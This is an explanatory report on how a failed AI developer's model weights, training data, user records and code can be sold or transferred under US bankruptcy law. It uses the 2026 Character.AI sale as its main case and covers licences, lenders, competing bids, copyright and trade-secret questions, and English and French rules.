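# What happens to model weights, data and code when AI developers fail

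## What a failing AI developer leaves behind, and how it can change hands

Like other companies, AI developers fail when they run out of cash and can't borrow more. Someone then has to decide what happens to their assets, which include trained models, the data behind them, users' records and code. The first large case is Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters played by an AI model. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026. On December 2, it announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million. A Disney affiliate won some of the company's legal claims and a perpetual licence to some of its intellectual property for $20 million. A judge has yet to approve either deal.

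Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day when Character.AI picked it as lead bidder in November, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026). Being new does not make the company a bad owner, and Character.AI's models are not frontier models (those among the most capable at the time). But a developer with frontier models could go through the same court under the same rules. Could its models pass to an owner less careful than the company that built them, and would any rule prevent it?

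### What a developer holds

Rijo also describes an inventory from the Character.AI case. The schedule that the company filed with the court covers its website and apps, all its AI models and weights, users' account information and chats, advertising and analytics data, the brand and nine patents. A second list names 55 contracts that the buyer would take over.

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training and stored as files, that determine what an AI model does. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary consumer drive. Someone who has the weights, software for running models (much of it free) and the small files that describe the model's structure can run the model on rented chips. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a new trade or undo the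 training that made it refuse dangerous requests.

A developer seldom has just one set of weights. It will usually also have stored older models, snapshots from partway through training, versions tuned for particular customers, and unreleased experiments. It may also have the raw version of each model, from before it was trained to refuse any requests. A sale of "all" models and weights would presumably include these unless the terms exclude them, so a buyer could get models that the public never had and that the developer may have thought unfit for release.

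Training data is less immediately useful, because its holder would have to pay for the computing again to train a new model. A new owner needs user records, including accounts and chat histories, to keep a service going, and can also use them for advertising or further training. The code that serves a model to customers is fairly easy to replace if the model has a standard design, but the code that prepares data and runs training can embody years of trial and error.

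Much of a developer's know-how leaves with its staff, but some stays behind in writing. In *The New Distressed Asset*, Gregory Ewing and McKay Holley, lawyers at Spencer Fane, point to internal chat archives, engineering records and human raters' judgments of a model's answers. They think a conventional adviser would overlook these records, although other AI developers will pay for them as training material. They rank storage and computing contracts a close second in value. Such a contract can matter a great deal to a buyer with no chips of its own.

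A failed developer's assets are worth more together. Weights, serving software and a supply of chips make a working service. With the brand and user records as well, a new owner can continue the old product, which is the case Smirks and Pangs addresses. A buyer who wants to build the next model also needs the training code and data, and ideally some of the staff. Someone who only wants to misuse the existing model needs just the weights and a few rented machines.

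Weights also differ from a factory, the sort of asset people usually picture in a bankruptcy sale, because a seller can hand them over and still have them. Copying weights costs almost nothing, so the seller, a cloud provider's backup system and a departing engineer might each still have a set after the sale closes. The buyer can run the weights without the seller's help. A court can order a holder to delete the files, but it cannot find copies it does not know about, and a developer that later discovers a flaw in a model cannot withdraw it from someone else's machines.

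A bankrupt AI company may hold a model's files without having the right to sell them. When a company files for bankruptcy, everything it owns or has rights in becomes its estate, which is held for its creditors, and the estate has no more rights than the company had. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, 2026) covers two common situations. In the first, the company fine-tuned a model that it had licensed from someone else. It has the resulting files and controls its own additions, but the original owner's licence may forbid passing the model on. In the second, the company used a model such as ChatGPT over the internet, through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). It has no weights, only a contract for access, which it may not be able to transfer. The paper's scope excludes companies that build and run their own models. This is the most important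 case for capable models, and the one in which the estate is most likely to hold weights that it can deliver to a buyer.

### The routes out

The simplest route is acquisition. Another company buys the whole developer, usually by buying its shares, and the weights stay in the same company under a new parent. The board negotiates the sale and the shareholders approve it. The company still owes its debts afterward, so buyers tend to avoid this route once a developer is deep in trouble.

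In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a developer's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company, as Google did with Character.AI in 2024. The developer's board decides whether to make the deal. Afterwards, both companies can hold the same weights, but the people who understand them work for the large company, and the developer may be short of staff and money.

In an asset sale, the buyer takes chosen items and the debts stay with the company. Outside bankruptcy, the board can arrange such a sale. A lender can too if the company pledged its assets as security for a loan. After a default, the lender can generally seize and sell those assets without a judge's approval. A bankruptcy filing stops the lender, at least for a time, because it automatically suspends foreclosures and repossessions, as U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11* explains.

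In bankruptcy, assets usually change hands through a Section 363 sale, a court-approved sale under the US Bankruptcy Code that is usually held by auction. The buyer typically takes the assets free and clear, without the debts and claims attached to them. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which reproduces the court's notice to bidders in the Character.AI case, illustrates who does what. The company runs the process, an investment bank fields the bids, creditors and others may object in writing, and the judge rules at a hearing. The sale had two tracks, one for Disney's licence and one for everything else. For the second track, the company drafted a standard contract that hands over the assets "as is", according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

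A developer can also give its weights away by making its model open-weight, meaning that anyone may download the weights. A board can decide to do this in an afternoon, for reasons such as principle or a wish for the work to outlive the company. Creditors may well object, and a trustee can often undo gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy. That power is nearly useless for weights, because the trustee could perhaps sue the directors but could not recover the copies people had downloaded.

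Reorganisation under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code is meant to keep the company in business. Management normally stays in charge, and the company is called a debtor in possession because it keeps control of its assets under court supervision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bankruptcy Basics* (2022), it can do everyday business without the court's permission, but anything out of the ordinary, including a sale of substantially all its assets, requires notice, a hearing and the judge's approval. Management is monitored by a committee, ordinarily the creditors with the seven largest unsecured claims, and by the US trustee, a Justice Department official. The judge can replace management with a case trustee for fraud, dishonesty, incompetence or gross mismanagement, though this is rare, according to the U.S. Courts guide.

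The company then proposes a plan for its debts, and creditors vote on it in classes. A class accepts when creditors with at least two-thirds of the money owed, and more than half of the claims by number, vote in favour. The judge must also find that the plan is workable and that any creditor who has not accepted it gets at least what a liquidation would have paid. If the plan succeeds, the weights stay with the company. The company's owners may still change, since plans often give creditors shares in place of their debts, and a lender with no interest in AI can end up controlling a model. Many Chapter 11 cases never get this far. Character.AI filed under Chapter 11 and went straight to selling its assets.

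In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee takes over from management, collects and sells the company's property, and distributes the proceeds. The company gets no release from its debts and is usually expected to dissolve. The Congressional Research Service cites a court's observation that managers who know the assets can sometimes get more for them than a trustee would. The difference might be large for AI models. A trustee whose experience is in restaurants and real estate may not know which folder on a rented server holds the valuable model, or the dangerous one, and the engineers who know have probably left. A trustee may also abandon property that is not worth the trouble of selling. Abandoned files stay where they are until somebody copies them or the storage provider deletes them.

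Deletion can result from that kind of neglect, or it can be deliberate. A board might destroy weights it thinks are too risky to sell, but if the company is insolvent, the directors risk a lawsuit for wasting an asset that in effect belonged to the creditors. After a bankruptcy filing, they would almost certainly need the judge's permission. Regulators and courts can also issue a model deletion order, which requires a developer to destroy a model because it was built from unlawfully obtained data. In all these cases, copies may survive if the list of copies is incomplete.

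### Who gets paid, and in what order

The order in which claims are paid explains much of how the people in charge behave. Secured lenders come first, and are paid from the proceeds of whatever the company pledged to them. Next come the priority claims ranked in section 507 of the Bankruptcy Code. For an AI developer, the main ones are the costs of the bankruptcy itself, staff wages from the last 180 days (up to a cap), contributions to staff benefit plans, customers' deposits and certain taxes. Ordinary unsecured creditors share what remains in proportion to what the company owes them. They might include a cloud provider with unpaid bills, or a family suing over harm caused by a chatbot. Shareholders come last and usually get nothing.

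Suppose a sale brings in $50 million. Of that, $20 million repays a lender with security over everything, $8 million covers the costs of the case, and $4 million goes to wages and taxes. That leaves $18 million for unsecured creditors who are owed $90 million, so they get 20 cents on the dollar. If a second bidder offers $10 million more, all of it goes to those creditors, who then get about 31 cents on the dollar. The unsecured creditors, who include people injured by the product, therefore have a strong financial reason to want the higher bid, whoever makes it.

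A judge has limited power to change this. In *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp.* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the order of payment is absolute unless the affected creditors consent. Lipson (2018), in *The Secret Life of Priority*, describes the ruling as a "no" to the idea that courts might rearrange the order to serve some greater good. So a judge could not use part of the sale price to pay for, say, long-term monitoring of a risky model if that reduced the payment due to creditors who had not consented. Section 503 of the Code, however, counts the "actual, necessary costs and expenses of preserving the estate" among the costs of the bankruptcy. Secure storage of the weights during the case would plausibly qualify, since they are the estate's most valuable files, and its cost would then be among the first to be paid.

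### Where people disagree

There are four main views of what should happen to the weights. One is that they are ordinary property, which the court should sell for the best price it can get, leaving safety to other laws. A more sceptical view is that there is often little to sell, because weights lose most of their value without the accompanying rights and staff. Some people think nobody should be allowed to sell a model if its developer gathered the training data unlawfully. Those who worry most about misuse want someone to vet the buyer of any capable model before the transfer.

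These views rest on different values, but they also differ on four questions of fact. The first is whether bankruptcy courts consider who the buyer is. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the Character.AI judge made the company name the investment firm behind Smirks and Pangs, though identifying a buyer is much less than vetting it. The second is where failed developers' models have gone. If most went to large, established firms or to nobody, the fear of careless buyers looks weaker. The third is whether financial distress causes leaks, because a rule about sales cannot stop weights from leaking months before the filing. The fourth is whether legal duties follow the weights to a new owner. If they do, and somebody enforces them, who wins the auction matters less.

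## The view that model weights are ordinary property for a court to sell

Bankruptcy lawyers tend to start from this view. A failed developer owes people money, and its models are among its few valuable assets, so the court should sell them for the best price on offer.

The strongest argument for this view is that creditors would lose money if a court turned down a higher bid in favor of a more careful buyer. Some creditors are banks that can absorb the loss, but others are small suppliers or people injured by the product. They have already lost money by dealing with the company, and it is hard to see why they in particular should pay to make AI safer for everyone else.

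A sale can also keep the service running, so that a clinic that built its record-keeping around a model doesn't have to find and test a replacement. Courts have sold software companies for decades, under a procedure that, unlike a private sale, gives outsiders notice and a chance to object. If bankruptcy became the hardest place to sell a model, boards would probably sell earlier and in private. Lenders would also charge more if they couldn't count on selling the weights after a default, and this would hurt small developers most, including careful ones.

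People can hold this view and still think some models are dangerous. They argue that such a model is just as dangerous when a solvent company sells it, so a safety law should cover every transfer and leave the bankruptcy judge to deal with debts.

But the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), found virtually no cases showing how bankruptcy courts will treat AI assets. The best-known case, involving the app-building company Builder.ai, was mostly about alleged fraud. The sale process also leaves out people whom a careless buyer might later harm. They have no current claim against the company, so they have no vote and usually no standing to object.

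### From the estate to the buyer

Under section 541 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* (2011), the estate includes the company's property wherever it is and whoever holds it, including weights on a rented server abroad. Most contract terms that restrict the property's transfer, or that would take it from the company because it went bankrupt, do not keep it out of the estate.

If a court can sell model weights like other property, some safety promises become weaker. For example, if a developer promised an investor that it would give up its strongest model in bankruptcy, the promise would probably fail, because section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee sell property despite terms that bankruptcy triggers. A limit that already applied before the bankruptcy, such as a licensor's right to refuse a new licensee, is more likely to hold, since the estate gets only the rights the company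 had.

Section 363(b) of the Bankruptcy Code requires notice and a hearing before a sale outside the ordinary course of business, but sets no standard for approving one. Silberglied (2021), in *Can a Lower Bid for a Debtor's Assets Be Approved as "Better"*, points out that the Code also doesn't state what a sale is meant to achieve. Judges have supplied that goal themselves, and almost universally hold that the seller must try to maximise value for the estate and its creditors. They generally ask whether a proposed sale has a sound business reason, and avoid substituting their own judgment for the seller's.

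Section 363(b) does restrict some sales of personal data, and it provides for one government review of the buyer. In a large enough deal, the trustee must notify the federal antitrust authorities and wait 15 days, or longer if they or the court extend the period. That review concerns competition and applies only to deals worth well over $100 million. Character.AI's app and models sold at the bankruptcy auction for a bid of over $32 million, far below the threshold.

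Section 363(f) permits a free and clear sale if any one of five conditions holds for each outside interest in the property, such as a lender's lien:

- other law allows a sale free of the interest;
- its holder consents;
- it is a lien, and the price exceeds the total value of all liens on the property;
- there is a genuine dispute about it; or
- a court could make its holder accept money instead.

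The lien then normally moves to the sale proceeds. The order can also protect the buyer from some claims over the old company's conduct. An appeals court in the General Motors bankruptcy allowed this for claims that "flow from the debtor's ownership of the sold assets" (quoted in American Bankruptcy Institute conference materials, ABI 2025). Someone injured by a chatbot before the sale may therefore have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. The buyer is still liable for what it does with the model after the sale.

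Under section 363(m), a sale to a good-faith buyer stands even if an objector wins on appeal, unless a court paused the sale during the appeal. The bankruptcy rules provide a 14-day pause by default, but judges can waive it. Good faith means honest dealing in the sale. Courts check for fraud, collusion between bidders and attempts to take unfair advantage, so a buyer with poor security and no safety staff can still qualify. Courts examine sales to insiders more closely. In 2015, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Michigan refused to approve the sale of Family Christian, a chain of shops, to a winning bidder who was an insider.

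### What customers with a licence keep

A bankrupt developer may have licensed its model to customers who run it on their own machines. Such a licence is usually an executory contract, one in which both sides still have important duties to perform. Section 365 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code lets the debtor keep or reject the contract, with the court's approval. Rejection counts as a breach that happened just before the bankruptcy, so the customer has a claim for damages alongside the other unsecured creditors.

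A licensee used to risk losing the technology as well. The U.S. House of Representatives noted in *H.Rep. No. 100-1012* (1988) that courts treated the rejection of these licences like that of most other contracts. In the best-known case, *Lubrizol* (1985), a bankrupt company cut off a licensee's right to use a metal-coating process. Congress responded by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code through *Public Law 100-506* (1988).

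Suppose a hospital group pays a developer $1 million a year for a copy of a medical model, and the licence has three years left. If the developer rejects the licence, the group can generally treat it as over and claim damages. It can instead keep using the model for the three years, plus any extension the licence gives it by right, but it must go on paying the full $1 million a year, with no deduction for lost support. It can still enforce any exclusive rights it bargained for, and demand a copy of the weights if the contract promised one. But it can't make the estate do further work, so it gets no updates, and no repair if someone finds a way around the model's safeguards.

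These rights cover only "intellectual property", as *Section 101(35A) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2010) defines it. The definition includes trade secrets, patentable inventions, copyrighted works, plant varieties and the layouts of computer chips. Congress wrote it in 1988, and it does not mention model weights.

Trade secret law fits weights best. The law firm Baker Donelson, in an article also called *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, thinks a licence to secret weights would probably qualify. But the developer must have taken reasonable steps to keep them secret, and a company that has been cutting its security staff may struggle to show that. Copyright protection is less certain because US law requires a human author, and an automated process sets the weights. These questions mainly affect licensees and don't prevent a sale, since section 541 covers property of every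 kind.

The Supreme Court filled much of the gap in *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019). Tempnology, a sportswear maker, had licensed its trademarks to a distributor, Mission. It went bankrupt, rejected the contract, and argued that Mission could no longer use the trademarks because the Bankruptcy Code's definition of intellectual property leaves trademarks out. The Court disagreed, holding that rejection breaches a contract but does not cancel it, so the licensee keeps whatever rights would survive a breach outside bankruptcy.

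By the same logic, a customer with its own copy of a model could probably keep running it even if weights fell outside the definition, but it would lack the rights in section 365(n), such as the right to demand a copy. A customer that only reaches the model over the internet is worse off under either rule, because the developer can stop providing the service.

Baker Donelson adds that licensees' rights under section 365(n) generally survive a sale. Other companies may therefore be able to lawfully run the same model for years after the auction, and safety conditions that bind only the winner would not apply to them.

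### What a lender can take

A lender's rights over weights come mostly from state law, under each state's version of Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code. The developer signs an agreement that describes the collateral, and the lender files a short public notice, normally in the state where the developer is incorporated. Weights would usually count as "general intangibles", a catch-all category that includes software. When a lender relies on a registered copyright, courts have also required a filing at the US Copyright Office.

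Baker Donelson warns that weights and data may not fit standard descriptions of collateral. If a lender never filed notice of its security interest, a bankruptcy trustee can generally set that interest aside, and the lender shares the proceeds with the unsecured creditors.

After a default, a lender can seize collateral without going to court if it does not breach the peace. It can tow away a truck, but to take weights it needs passwords, a cooperative cloud provider or a court order, and the developer may have kept copies. The lender can then sell the weights publicly or privately, as long as every aspect of the sale is commercially reasonable. It can also keep them in settlement of the debt if the developer agrees and no other creditor with an interest in them objects. In a private sale, the lender has to notify the developer and certain other creditors, but not the public, so this could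 be among the hardest transfers of a model for an outsider to notice.

Bankruptcy makes the process public. In *United States v. Whiting Pools, Inc.* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the estate includes property in which a creditor has a security interest. The tax authorities had seized a company's equipment before it filed for bankruptcy, and they had to give it back. In return, a secured lender can ask the court to protect the value of its interest. Under section 363(k), it can also usually bid the debt it is owed at the auction. A lender with a $20 million claim can bid $20 million without paying cash, and it gets the model if nobody bids more.

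### A higher bid and a more careful one

Suppose a developer owes $20 million to a lender with security over all its assets and $60 million to unsecured creditors. One bidder, Northgate, offers $32 million without conditions. Another, Southgate, offers $27 million and promises to guard the weights closely, test the model before any new release, and never publish or resell it. Ignoring the costs of the case, the lender gets its $20 million either way. The unsecured creditors would share $12 million from Northgate's offer, or 20% of what they are owed, but only $7 million, or about 12%, from Southgate's. Accepting the offer with safety conditions would therefore cut their payout by more than 40%.

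Sale procedures usually call for a bid that is "higher and better", which Silberglied thinks should read "higher or otherwise better". He found that courts often accept a lower headline price, but nearly always because the bid is worth more to creditors once someone has done the sums. Southgate could qualify in several ways:

- **It could take on debts.** If it agreed to pay $25 million of the unsecured claims itself, the other unsecured creditors would share $7 million between claims of $35 million. They would get 20%, the same as from Northgate.
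- **It could close sooner.** If the developer is losing $1 million a week, closing six weeks earlier more than covers the $5 million gap.
- **It could be more certain to close.** Silberglied's formula multiplies each price by the chance that the deal goes through. If Southgate is certain to pay, Northgate needs at least an 84% chance of closing to match it.

The unsecured creditors might accept a lower chance of Northgate closing than the formula implies, because the first $20 million goes to the lender whichever bidder wins. Even if a failed deal would leave them with nothing, they do better on average with Northgate as long as that chance is above about 58%.

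A bidder's past conduct can matter here. Silberglied describes a court that upheld the rejection of a bid potentially $1 million higher, because the bidder was litigious and had defaulted on an earlier deal with the same company. A poor safety record would count only if it threatened the closing, as it might if the buyer needed a government's permission to take the weights and seemed unlikely to get it. A safety law outside bankruptcy could therefore make Southgate's bid the better one on purely financial grounds.

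If Southgate has only its safety promises to offer, it has little precedent to rely on. In *After Six* (1993), a company chose the higher of two bids although the lower bidder had agreed to hire its former workers. The judge was "somewhat appalled" but approved the sale, because the choice was the company's to make. He wrote that he would also have approved the lower bid if the company had chosen it. That remark was not binding, and Silberglied found no case in the next 27 years that relied on it to accept a lower bid.

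The question came up again in 2020, when BJ Services chose a $1 million offer that might save ten jobs over its lender's $1.1 million offer. The judge leaned towards the lower offer if the law let him consider public policy, according to a hearing transcript quoted in *Bring Me a Higher Bid*, an ABI article. The parties settled before he could rule. The article favours letting courts weigh public interests, but says it is unclear whether they have the power to do so.

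Silberglied thinks choosing jobs over money is a policy decision, in which a company's directors have no special expertise. A company could still ask the court to approve the lower bid, but it would need to persuade the judge, who would not have to defer to its choice. Silberglied expects courts to treat other social benefits similarly, and safety would presumably be one of them.

He would consider an exception for public benefit corporations, whose founding documents commit them to a public purpose as well as profit. Delaware law requires their directors to balance the two. OpenAI's main operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so two of the developers with the most capable models might have more freedom than most to choose a Southgate. Silberglied knew of no court that had decided such a case, and creditors would surely fight the choice.

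Someone who already has rights in the property may have a better chance of opposing a sale. In 2009, a judge rejected a much higher bid for the Phoenix Coyotes hockey team because it did not protect the National Hockey League's right to control where its teams play. A partner with a contractual say over where a model may run could try the same argument, although a judge might well decide that money would be enough to compensate the partner.

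Even if Southgate won the auction, Northgate might then make a higher offer. Courts differ on whether to accept late bids. According to Debtwire, the judge in the sale of Rite Aid's ice cream business refused a higher offer made after the auction, while the judge in the sale of the genetic-testing company 23andMe accepted one. Swanson describes the *Parkcliffe* case, in which maximising value took precedence over completing the agreed deal.

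Southgate would therefore probably lose if it relied only on its safety promises. A seller that cares about safety would do better to act before the auction. As Pillsbury explains in *Judicial Concerns in Allowing Late Upset Bids* (2024), the debtor proposes criteria that bids must meet and asks the court to approve them. If those criteria included Southgate's promises, Northgate could not make its unconditional offer. Creditors could rightly object that the conditions would lower the price.

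A government or charity could instead add a little over $5 million to Southgate's bid. This fits the ordinary-property view, since the public would pay for public safety and the creditors would lose nothing. But Northgate could raise its offer too, and the donor would have to find out about the sale and provide the money within weeks.

### England and France

In England, an administrator takes over from the directors. Under the Insolvency Act 1986, the administrator must first try to rescue the company if that is practicable and serves the creditors. Otherwise, the administrator usually aims for a better result for creditors as a whole than a liquidation would give. The administrator must take reasonable care to get the best price the circumstances allow, so Southgate would fare no better there. The administrator can usually sell without asking a court first, but in the first eight weeks,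 sales of substantial assets to people connected with the company need the creditors' approval or an independent report.

French courts have more to consider when a liquidator sells a whole business. Under the Commercial Code, the court chooses between offers according to how durably each would preserve jobs, how well it would pay creditors and how likely the buyer is to perform, so it can accept a lower price. Safety is not one of the criteria, so Southgate would have to win by keeping more of the staff. The court can, however, forbid the buyer to resell some or all of the assets for a period it sets, a power the US Bankruptcy Code does not expressly give judges. If the liquidator sells the weights separately from the business, a supervising judge authorises the sale, and the test based on jobs does not apply.

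## The view that weights are worth little without the rights and people around them

Some bankruptcy lawyers think a failed developer has less to sell than the ordinary-property view assumes. A working model depends on data, code, computing contracts and staff, and the developer may have borrowed or rented most of these. Since the estate gets only the rights the developer had, a buyer could pay for weights and then find that it can't lawfully run, retrain or sell access to them. A lender that accepted the model as security could recover much less than it expected.

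A court cannot sell a failed developer's staff along with its weights, so a buyer has to persuade each engineer to join. By the time of an auction, many have probably found other jobs. Without them, the buyer can run the model but may struggle to improve it or work out why it fails.

Character.AI's prices fit this view. Google paid a $2.7 billion licensing fee in a 2024 deal that also took key staff, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026), a news aggregator's summary. The two winning bids in December 2026 totaled a little over $52 million, about 2% of that fee. The loss of staff can't explain the whole difference, because AI had advanced in those two years and a bankrupt seller can't hold out for a better price.

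Open models offer another test of this view because anyone can download their weights for free. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a survey in which open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to tooling. About a quarter of the developers complained of computing costs, and nearly as many complained that models were difficult to deploy and host. Still, 79% of the developers used open models, so plenty of companies use weights without help from the people who trained the models.

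### Licences that need the owner's consent

Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code protects customers who license technology from a company that later goes bankrupt. Section 365(c)(1) applies when the bankrupt company had licensed the technology from someone else.

A bankrupt company can normally keep a contract ("assume" it) and then transfer it to a buyer ("assign" it), even if the contract forbids a transfer. Someone must make up the missed payments, and the buyer must show that it will meet the contract's terms. A bankrupt company can usually transfer cloud computing contracts this way.

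Section 365(c)(1) makes an exception where another law would let the other party refuse to deal with a substitute. The classic example is a singer's contract, because a theatre that booked one singer doesn't have to accept another. Courts have treated non-exclusive licences of patents and copyrights similarly. Such a licence is little more than a promise not to sue a particular user, and the owner may care a lot who that user is. For example, a company that licensed its model to a start-up has not agreed to license it to the start-up's largest competitor.

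A buyer therefore usually needs the owner's consent, unless the licence already allows a transfer to whoever buys the business. Courts disagree about whether the bankrupt company needs consent just to keep the licence for itself. The Code says that it may not "assume or assign" such a contract, and some courts take the word "or" literally. They ask whether the owner could refuse a hypothetical new licensee, even if nobody has proposed one. Morgan Lewis describes three approaches:

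| Test | Where courts use it | Can the company keep the licence without consent? | Can it pass the licence to a buyer without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits | No | No |
| Actual | First and Fifth Circuits | Yes, if it does not intend a transfer | No |
| *Footstar* | Bankruptcy court in the Southern District of New York | Yes, if management is still in charge, but a trustee cannot | No |

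Delaware, where Character.AI filed, is in the Third Circuit, so the hypothetical test applies there. The choice of test matters to a company that wants to reorganise and carry on, but not to one that is selling everything. In Delaware, the owner of a licensed model could block a reorganisation as well as a sale, even though the same company would still be using the model. Morgan Lewis therefore suggests considering the local test before filing.

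The owner should at least hear about a proposed transfer. In the Character.AI case, the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* said that the other parties to contracts a buyer might take over would receive a separate notice and have a separate procedure for objecting.

Developers that train their own models can face the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2026, a group of technology companies launched the Shared AI License Foundation, which helps its members get non-exclusive licences to basic AI patents. A buyer that isn't a member may have to negotiate its own licences.

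### A product built on a licensed model

Suppose a developer called Fernhill sells a model that drafts insurance claims. Fernhill has a non-exclusive license to a base model from Oakmont, which it fine-tuned on 400,000 of its own claim files. Fernhill then goes bankrupt in Delaware. It owns the claim files, the training code and the brand, but every copy of its product contains a slightly altered version of Oakmont's weights.

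A bidder would pay $12 million for the working business. If Oakmont refuses consent, the bidder can fine-tune an open-weight model on Fernhill's files instead. If that costs $2 million and losing customers during the changeover costs another $3 million, the business is worth $7 million to the bidder. Oakmont can therefore demand up to $5 million for its consent, and Fernhill's creditors bear the loss.

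The size of that loss depends on how good the alternatives are. Oakmont could demand most of the $12 million if no open model came close to its own, but its refusal would hardly matter if an open model worked just as well and switching were cheap. The growth of open-weight models has probably weakened this part of the sceptical view. A buyer of a product built on one can often download the base model and accept the publisher's terms directly, although some publishers exclude certain users or uses.

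Developers sometimes keep their fine-tuning in an adapter, a small separate file of changes to the base model. If Fernhill did this, it could sell the adapter without handing over Oakmont's weights. But an adapter works only with the base model it was made for, so the natural buyers would be Oakmont and its other licensees.

### What stops other people from using the weights

A buyer also wants to know whether it can keep competitors from using the same weights. Copyright probably won't help much in the United States. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives two main reasons. The first is that weights have no human author, since developers choose the data and the training method but not the individual numbers. The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an AI model to someone giving instructions to a commissioned artist,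 and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training just as well. The second reason is that weights are functional, and copyright doesn't cover a procedure or a method of operation, however someone writes it down.

The best counterargument is that copyright covers the object code of ordinary software, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though few people can read it. But a compiler produces object code from instructions that a programmer wrote, and nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights.

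A developer might also claim copyright in its selection of training data. US law protects a collection only if the selection was creative, and gathering whatever is on the internet probably doesn't qualify. A developer could even argue that its weights store copies of works it owns, but it would be reluctant to, because people who sue AI developers make much the same argument about their own works. The code that runs a model is probably protected by copyright, but a competitor can usually write or download a substitute.

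This reasoning also weakens Oakmont's position. Its right to refuse Fernhill's buyer depends on the special treatment of copyright and patent licences. If its weights aren't protected by copyright, Oakmont would need to rely on a patent, copyright in some accompanying code, or a similar rule for trade secrets. The argument is untested, but it makes it hard for sceptics to claim both that nobody owns weights and that their owner can veto a sale.

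A more basic limit is that contracts bind only the people who agree to them. If a buyer promises never to publish a model and then does, the promise doesn't bind strangers who download it. Meta sent takedown requests to unofficial sites hosting its Llama model, but gave up once copies had spread and people began to contest the requests. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use.

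A promise may be unenforceable even against the person who made it, because federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts that follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) rarely apply this rule to contracts. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, applies it more readily, and did so when it rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google had breached its terms by copying transcriptions. A condition in a negotiated sale contract is more likely to be enforceable than website terms. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge rejected X's claims over copied posts but distinguished X's standard terms from a deal between two sophisticated parties. A safety condition written into a bankruptcy sale could therefore bind the buyer, but not someone who obtained the weights without agreeing to it.

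That leaves trade secret law, which gives a buyer a claim against someone who steals the weights or uses them knowing they were stolen. But it allows independent invention and reverse engineering. A rival that trains its own model on the original model's answers can reproduce much of its behaviour without seeing the weights, and Henderson and Lemley find it unclear whether this counts as reverse engineering.

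A neglected company can lose its secrets by accident. After layoffs, former employees' passwords may still work, or a contractor may keep a copy that nobody asks about. Someone trying to raise money might send the files to an investor without a confidentiality agreement. One such lapse need not end legal protection, since the company's precautions need only be reasonable and an employee who signed a confidentiality agreement must still honour it. But if the weights spread across the internet, the buyer would have little chance of stopping people who had no part in the leak from using them.

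The sale itself creates risks, because bidders want to inspect what they are buying. A careful seller can let them test the model through an interface and give the files only to the winner. The buyer should also take over the confidentiality agreements with staff and contractors, or it may find them hard to enforce.

### Lawsuits over what the model learned

Spencer Fane warns that a free and clear order may not protect the buyer from liability for copyright infringement through its own use of the model. If a developer trained a chatbot on books it had copied without permission, and the chatbot recites a chapter after the sale, the buyer may be liable. The firm also raises a question about licensed training data. A publisher may try to end its licence when the developer fails, and courts haven't settled whether using the trained model would then be unlawful.

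If the weights contain copies of the training works, a buyer might infringe copyright just by storing the model or loading it onto another machine. Otherwise, the buyer's main worry is what the model produces.

The most important recent American ruling leaves this question open. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, trained a legal search engine on about 25,000 memos, many of them based on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters publishes. In September 2026, the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) held that this was not fair use, the exception that permits some copying without a licence. The court stressed that Ross aimed to compete directly with Thomson Reuters. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Ross had already closed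 its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

Bankruptcy judges in Delaware must follow the Third Circuit, but the ruling concerned copying for training, which Ross itself had done. If someone had bought the search engine from a bankruptcy estate, Thomson Reuters would have needed a further argument to sue over its later use. The engine answered questions only with passages from judges' opinions, which have no copyright, and generated no text of its own. A buyer of a chatbot that can reproduce its training data would be in a weaker position.

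*Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), in which authors sued over the training of Llama, did involve generative AI. But the judge didn't analyse whether weights are copies, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). He considered memorisation only for the risk that the model's answers would harm the market for the books, and found little proof of it.

A German court went much further in a case that GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. In November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" and that how memorisation works in detail was irrelevant. German law lets developers copy works to assemble training data, but the court did not extend this exception to training the model itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).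 The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a case tracker entry that lists an appeal as pending.

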